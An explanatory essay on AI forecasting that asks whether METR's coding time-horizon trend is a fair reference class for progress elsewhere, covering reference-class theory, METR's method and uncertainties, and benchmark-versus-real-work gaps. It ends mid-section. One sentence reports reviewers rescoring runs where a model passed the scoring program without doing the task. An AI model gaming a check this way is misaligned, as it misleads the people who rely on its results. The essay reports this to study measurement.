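# Is coding progress a fair guide to AI progress in general? Reference-class errors in AI forecasting

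## What is a reference class, and how can coding be the wrong one?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work, and how much will change once they can. Much of their evidence comes from coding, where AI has improved quickly and researchers have measured the improvement over several years. Coding therefore provides one of the best trend lines available, and many forecasts extend it to AI research or to work in general. This is justified only to the extent that the causes of progress in coding also operate in those areas.

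A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the current case to base a forecast on. The source field is the one the data come from, and the target field is the one the forecast is about. Here the source field is coding, and the target field may be AI research, accountancy or the economy as a whole. Most of the data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models.

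### The reference class problem

An insurer estimates a man's chance of living another year from what happened to people like him, but he resembles different groups of people in different ways. John Venn, the nineteenth-century English logician, illustrated the problem with an invented John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, against 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Each figure is correct for its group, and Smith belongs to all three, so the insurer's estimate depends on which group she chooses.

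Sometimes the classes are nested, as when thirty-year-old men are a subset of men, and men are a subset of animals. The insurer can then narrow the class step by step. Each step makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer cases, until there are too few to give a stable figure. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

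The rule doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither is narrower than the other. Suppose, as Venn did, that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. If Smith is an Englishman with consumption, the two figures lead to opposite predictions. Most people would use the figure for consumption, because lungs matter more to health than birthplace does, but that judgment relies on knowledge about causes that isn't in either figure. The only real solution is to collect figures on Englishmen with consumption.

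Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival accounts face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster who calls her number a personal judgement still has to decide which description of the case should shape it.

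AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI models, belongs to more than one reference class, like the consumptive Englishman. A good deal of it is programming, but a good deal is also deciding which experiments should get computing time, which is more like scientific judgement than writing code to a specification. A forecast based on the coding record may therefore differ from one based on the record on open-ended research. A forecaster needs either an account of the causes of progress or data on AI R&D itself to choose between them.

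### Forecasting from a reference class

The practical use of reference classes comes from psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, found that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore the record of earlier cases. They called this the inside view. A forecaster who takes it studies the plan, imagines how it will unfold and predicts from that. Someone who takes the outside view sets the details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out.

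Daniel Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, points out that the same expert had made both forecasts. He already had the relevant knowledge when he made the first one, but he didn't use it until Kahneman asked.

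Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for real comparability, works out how outcomes were distributed in that class, and places the new project within the distribution. In his data on transport projects, roads cost an average of 20.4% more to build than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and rail lines 44.7% more. Accuracy had not improved over the seventy years the data covered. If planners had merely lacked good data, their errors should have scattered around zero. Instead, the errors were heavily skewed toward underestimation, a bias that a forecaster can correct for by using past outcomes.

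The procedure works because it draws on many finished projects of one kind with known outcomes. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to legal work has only one field to draw on, and progress there is still under way, so she has no distribution of outcomes in which to place legal work. Flyvbjerg himself warned that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

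### The dispute over the "outside view" of AI

People who write about the future of AI have argued over this for two decades. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), a post to a mailing list on future technology, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process behind an innovation and never check how long similar innovations took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, replied in the same thread the next day that no past situation resembles the arrival of advanced AI closely enough to serve as a reference class (Yudkowsky, 2005). He thought the curriculum case worked because its reference class was obvious before anyone had an answer in mind. If a forecaster assembles a class after framing the question, the answer she expects will influence which cases she counts as relevant. Hanson replied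 that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that inside views fail so regularly that even a rough comparison with other cases usually does better.

Hanson later proposed his own reference class. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides history into a few eras, each with a steady doubling time much shorter than the last. Human hunters doubled in number about every 230,000 years and farmers about every 860, while the industrial economy came to double about every 15. Extrapolating from these jumps, he estimated that the economy would double every week or two in the next era.

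Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compared this with two other choices of reference class. Another writer had classed the same prediction with beliefs that a new world is coming, and put their success rate at zero. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Those cases suggest that anyone who expects more of the same will look far too cautious. He wrote that past cases tell us a lot about the next one when they are like balls drawn from one barrel, as with students who finish every essay a day before the deadline, but that farming and self-improving AI do not come from one barrel. He preferred to reason about causes and settle for loose, qualitative conclusions. *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts this method with "just extending the same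 graph on outward". Hanson objected in the comments to the 2010 post that he had offered many other arguments, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are.

In response to this dispute, Muehlhauser (2013) proposed a usable test in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. He argued that an outside view works best when the past cases share a causal structure with the new one, and that forecasters should combine several classes and then adjust for what they know about the mechanism. His example is the speed of single computer processors, which had risen for decades through several changes of hardware, so further growth looked safe. It stalled in 2004 because engineers could no longer cut energy use fast enough to control the heat. But knowing the mechanism did not by itself produce a good forecast. A researcher who went through the industry's roadmaps commented under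 the essay that the industry had identified the obstacles in good time, yet until 2007 it still published speed targets that proved far too high.

By 2021 people used the phrase "outside view" for almost anything, from expert surveys to a feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) guessed that only a fifth of its uses involved reference classes, and asked people to drop the phrase and name their actual method. Some readers thought this went too far, since the phrase still marks a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. In Kokotajlo's more specific terms, extending the coding trend to next year's coding is trend extrapolation. Applying the trend to medicine also requires an analogy from a single case, and the forecaster has to argue that the two fields are similar. The experimental evidence for reference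 class forecasting does not carry over to either method.

### From a benchmark to the economy

The trend comes from coding for several reasons, which David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave in episode 47 of AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025. METR measures software engineering, cybersecurity and AI R&D because the dangers it worries about most involve those skills. AI developers concentrate on the same areas. It is also easier to write a program that checks whether code works than one that checks whether a story is good. Rein also pointed out that "we're software engineers". METR's tasks take humans anywhere from a few seconds, such as guessing which of several files holds a password, to eight or ten hours. This range lets METR track models across many years by their time horizon, which is the length of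 task, measured in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed with a given probability, often 50%.

These are good reasons to measure coding, but several of them also suggest that coding is unusual. A task that can be checked automatically is easy to score and also easy to train on, because the developer can reward the model for each correct answer. Rein accepted that results from the fields developers care about most may overstate what AI can do in other fields.

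A forecaster who uses coding benchmark scores to predict effects on the economy makes several inferences, often without saying so. To get from the benchmarks to real software work, she has to show that a model which solves well-specified tasks can also handle vague requirements, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. To get from software work to AI R&D, she needs evidence about choosing research directions, and about experiments that take just as long however fast the code is written. To extend the forecast to other occupations, she needs to know whether they have similar training data and similarly easy ways to check an answer, and whether they involve physical work. For the economy as a whole, she also needs to know how all these jobs depend on one another.

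Suppose a forecaster gives each of the first three inferences an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. They probably are not independent, since a general improvement in models would help at every stage, so the right figure may well be higher. Still, the benchmark is weaker evidence for the end of the chain than for the beginning. Some forecasters also make a shorter argument, that if AI automates AI R&D, the better models that follow might master other occupations even if today's coding skill carries over poorly. That argument depends almost entirely on the AI R&D step.

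### Four ways for the inference to fail

There is a level gap when the target field follows the same trend as coding but starts lower. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months in both coding and bookkeeping, but is eight times shorter in bookkeeping. Bookkeeping then needs three doublings to reach coding's present level, and it stays eighteen months behind for as long as both trends last. If the doubling time is *d* and the starting point is *k* times lower, the delay is *d* × log₂ *k*. A forecaster who overlooks the gap will predict a date that is too early by this fixed amount.

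With a rate gap, the target field improves more slowly or more quickly than coding, so the error in a forecast based on coding grows over time. Suppose coding and contract drafting start with the same horizon, which then doubles every six months in coding and every eighteen months in drafting. After three years, the horizon has grown 64-fold in coding and fourfold in drafting. A lower score in the target field today could reflect either a rate gap or a level gap, so telling them apart requires measurements from at least two dates.

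A measurement gap is a difference between what a benchmark scores and what the real work requires. For example, a model's billing program might pass every automatic test, but a company might reject it because none of its engineers can maintain the code. A gap like this can undermine the forecast even for software, before anyone extends it to other fields.

The last failure, aggregation error, is treating success at some tasks as automation of a whole job, research process or economy that also depends on other tasks. A forecaster would make this error by learning that AI drafts nearly all of a hospital's discharge letters and concluding that it has automated the doctors. If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 80% of a job's hours, and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only five times faster.

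### The class that is too narrow

A forecaster who tries to avoid this mistake may make the opposite one and choose too narrow a class. She correctly observes that radiology is not coding, so she counts only AI's record in radiology, and then only its record in hospitals like hers. Each restriction is defensible by itself, but together they leave her with no cases, like an insurer who insists on figures for men exactly like John Smith. Forecasters in this position usually rely on their impression of what AI can do at the moment.

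Such impressions have a poor record. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued in an influential paper on which jobs computers could take over that automation depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Models that learn from data later did many tasks for which nobody had written the rules. In both cases, people assumed that later AI would resemble the AI of the day.

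Coding progress is evidence about progress in radiology to the extent that the same causes drive both. Some causes are plainly shared, since developers build general models, and a better model may be better at both reading scans and writing programs. Rein argued in the AXRP interview that if the methods that work for coding are general, extending them to other fields may be largely a matter of commercial effort. He called how far they generalise an open question.

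Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, so a forecast for a field with such tasks should use that field's own trend, with the coding trend as a check. Where AI cannot yet do the work at all, there is no such trend, and he would instead estimate the task's difficulty from the available training data, how hard it is to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the computing power that a human brain needs for the task.

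## What does the coding trend measure, and how reliable is it?

Any faults in the coding trend carry over when a forecaster extends it to another field. The trend most people have in mind is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of software task each leading model can handle against the model's release date. METR measures length by how long a task takes a human, which makes the chart look easy to read, but people often misread it.

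### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and each has a program that scores the result.

METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

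METR then gives each model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task, with limits on running time and the amount of text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore them.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

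Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, which makes that factor about 1.8.

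A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and a β of 0.6 has about a 65% chance of success on a 20-hour task and a 35% chance on an 80-hour task. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the model's 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 40 hours, at about 8 hours, or one working day.

The formula would also give a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes, but there is little reason to trust it at such a high success rate. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, or failures caused by the faults would obscure the ones METR wanted to count.

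The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizons themselves are estimated without using the release dates. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding and not built into the method.

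### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with METR's current estimates, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

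The 50% is also easy to misunderstand. It is an average across tasks, and a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a given task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, repeated runs all gave the same result 83% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if each run had succeeded or failed independently, with the probability given by the fitted curve. A manager with a particular job in mind would therefore learn more by trying the model on it than by reading the chart.

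METR designs its tasks to be fair to both people and models. The instructions contain everything the worker needs, and a program can check the result. An engineer at a company usually relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the existing code, so she may do equivalent work much faster than METR's contractors. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and because it expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

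Kwa also warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or more. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

He also says that METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. He thinks it is hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overstate performance in real use, because developers also train models on tasks of this kind. Human time doesn't predict success on every set of software tasks. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's chance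 of completing it, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

### From seven months to 3.6

The estimated horizon has grown from about an hour to about a working week since METR introduced the measure, and the estimated doubling time has roughly halved.

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time estimated around then |
|---|---|---|---|
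| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 7 months |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.4 months, for 2025 alone |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | about 4 months |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | about 3.6 months |

The seven-month doubling time described models released since 2019. The original paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. By August 2025 the evidence was somewhat better. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

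METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summed up the result as tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold growth under a seven-month doubling time. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

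Within a few months the new suite was also too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Some are also more open-ended, and models do less well on those. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra and the 3.6-month doubling time, citing The Information. So the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

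The seven-month doubling time describes the long-run trend and the 3.6-month one the recent pace, so they don't really conflict. In January 2026 Kwa still put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, but noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster has to choose which pace to extend. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027 at the recent pace and in early 2028 at the long-run pace, whereas the original paper's extrapolation gave 2030.

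So far, forecasts based on the slower rate have been too low. Had the horizon doubled every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025, it would have been about seven hours in November 2026, less than a fifth of the reported figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making a similar mistake even after allowing for some acceleration. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

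There is also evidence of acceleration from outside METR's chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

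### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The individual horizons are much less certain than the chart's line makes them look. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress at the recent pace. Kwa says the error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction and widened as models approached the limit of the tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

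The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. METR estimates the 50% point from where a model's successes give way to failures, and a model that succeeds at most of the longest tasks provides few failures for that estimate. Only 19 of the software engineering tasks available in early 2026 would have taken people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its results would have been much the same even if its true horizon had been far above 12 hours. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but "about a work week" is still best treated as a rough estimate.

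The long tasks also have the least reliable human times. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, a problem most common among the long ones, and used an expert's estimate instead. The times depend on METR's conventions too. According to Kwa, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average task times by about 25%, while timing engineers at leading AI companies would lower them.

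Most such errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted nine days after the November update, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves those attempts out, arguing that people often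 failed for irrelevant reasons.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, misestimating it by a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the "16-hour" tasks really take people eight hours and the one-hour figure is right, there were only three doublings, of more than five months each. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem about the acceleration of 2025, since most of the longer tasks had no human timings. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that the public data cannot rule out. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than the recent acceleration, because it spans task lengths that differ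 by a factor of about 10,000, while the acceleration depends more on the long tasks.

### Is the logistic curve the right one?

METR assumes that a model's success rate declines along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) shows how this assumption can produce odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60% of its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes, because its failures at every task between two and four hours pulled the curve down. One reply to the post pointed out that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and that the exponential trend holds with any of them.

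The choice of curve still matters for individual models. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a logistic relationship. An internal METR analysis found that the logistic curve predicted unseen results at least as well as the alternatives it tried, but different reasonable choices gave substantially different horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the results became more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of the suite. METR had just corrected a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit), which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

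Nguyen and Fithian offer the most thorough alternative to METR's formula, which treats each doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty for AI. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f*(log₂ *t*), fitted to the data and the same for all 26 models they studied. In a second version they used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. This lets one two-hour task be harder for AI than another. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions scored better than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures of accuracy.

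The relationship they found is close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI however long they take people, so a model needed only a modest improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder, although it is also a tenfold step on METR's chart. The correction mainly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The different methods nearly agree for the strongest models in the data.

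But the same thing could happen again with longer tasks. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied went up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones should follow the same pattern. If tasks of 50 and 200 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could quickly raise a model's horizon from 50 to 200 hours, and the chart would show a burst of progress. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, the chart would show a slowdown even if models kept improving at the same rate.

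The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. METR's curve has only two parameters, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, even if it gets no worse at easier ones. The figure is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* agreed with Moss about which definition to use, but his own statistical model put the 80% horizons of recent AI models at about twice METR's figures. A forecaster who needs to know what AI can do reliably should probably treat the published 80% figures as rough.

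### How far can the line extend?

We can't tell from past data what shape the trend will take. Moss fitted four plausible curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends its exponential trend, which is a straight line on the logarithmic chart, by noting that it fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate would keep rising. It also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. That is a fair reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but there may still be one.

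A trend that gets steadily faster is also plausible. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but how much faster is very hard to estimate. He says that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's well-known forecasting model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. He adds that horizons of months or years may not have a clear meaning. METR's tasks involve no collaboration, but most projects of that length do, so nobody has specified how much help a model with a three-year horizon would get from a manager.

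### Does ability have a scale?

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI has no scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Forecasters need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Going from 98% to 99% on a very easy task may hardly matter, while any success at all in making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative.

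Time horizons don't fully avoid the problem, even though hours are a real unit. Hours measure the length of a task, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps in task length need not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response method also estimates each model's ability directly, and their rescaled estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. So METR's steady line doesn't depend only on the choice of hours as the unit. However, the ability estimates come from the same software tasks, and a different set of tasks could change the spacing of the scale.

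A forecaster who wants to know when models will complete week-long programming tasks can measure progress in hours without any theory of ability. But she goes beyond the data if she concludes from the shorter doubling time that AI in general is improving twice as fast. Comparing doubling times in two fields is difficult for a similar reason, since going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take a large improvement in ability in programming and a small one in bookkeeping.

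## Does benchmark success carry over to real software and research work?

A time horizon measures how well models do on tasks that METR wrote to be clear, complete and easy for a program to grade. Most paid work has few of these qualities. To predict how models will do on real software or research work, a forecaster has to know how much less often they succeed when tasks lack these qualities, and whether that gap changes as models improve.

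### Messier tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues examined both matters in the paper that introduced the time horizon. They listed 16 features of messy work and gave each of their tasks, except the very short ones, a point for every feature it had. The features included irreversible mistakes, conditions that changed during the work, information the worker had to seek out, and scoring that nobody had explained. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. On the same scale, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

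Among tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness went with a fall of roughly 8% in average success. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group, models had improved about as fast on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. A forecaster can therefore correct for the lower success on messier tasks by adding a delay.

However, the finding covers only the lower half of the messiness scale and models released up to early 2025. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are weak evidence about the trend because they come from one date. A score of zero can also hide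 a good deal of progress, since a nearly useful design counts the same as a hopeless one.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic grading doesn't measure whether anyone would want to use the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests, which the model never saw, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial further work.

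Four of the 15 attempts passed the developers' tests, but none of the four was finished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks, so the model had saved some work.

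The 38% is close to what METR's chart implies for a model with a horizon of about an hour. This suggests the tasks were not unusually hard to program and the difference came from the stricter standard. METR points out that large, mature projects have stricter documentation and formatting requirements than most software teams, and that a better set-up for the model might have narrowed the gap. The reviewers also did not run the projects themselves.

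METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026, this time with reviewers who decide which changes real projects accept. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were attempts by five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, at 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

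Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Their approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. It also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that result is weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, approval rose faster than the benchmark score.

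Another reason for forecasters to be careful with the slower rise is that a constant gap in horizon doesn't produce a constant gap in percentage points. Suppose approval always lags two doublings behind the tests, and METR's curve has its usual slope of 0.6. When the test score rises 30 points, from 20% to 50%, approval rises only 16 points, from 7% to 23%, even though both horizons are doubling at the same speed.

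The agents in the March study had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally revises after review. The newer models were also getting better at things the tests don't measure, and most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. This fits METR's 2025 guess that these softer skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. METR added that much depends on whether AI judges can reward good documentation and readable code in training as reliably as tests reward correct answers. Some benchmarks now score such qualities directly. FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition released in June 2026, grades code against criteria written by more than 20 maintainers.

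### Delegated work inside OpenAI

AI companies have more direct evidence, because every day their researchers give real tasks to AI agents (models that use tools and carry out many steps by themselves). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often these agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two ranges of task length.

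| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody checked each of these tasks by hand. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), explains that an AI classifier judged success and that OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Such a count is more likely to leave out work whose quality is hard to judge, so the September results probably describe the more checkable part of the job. EconoTimes reports that the November comparison used an updated method.

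Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The comparison is not exact because the two kinds of task may differ in length, but the lower figure is for programming. A forecaster who uses a single success rate for "coding" is averaging over very different kinds of work.

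The figures for unaided work also leave out much of what the agents get done. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This may be how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" while its agents were still failing at most half-day tasks without human help. OpenAI defines the intern as able to carry out, with human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

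Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Other researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. A failed attempt does much less harm if the researcher can spot it quickly.

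### Naam's comparison

OpenAI's figures are far below what the benchmark trend would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts badly mislead people about both AI's present abilities and their growth. He compared the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time on benchmarks with the equivalent length inside the companies.

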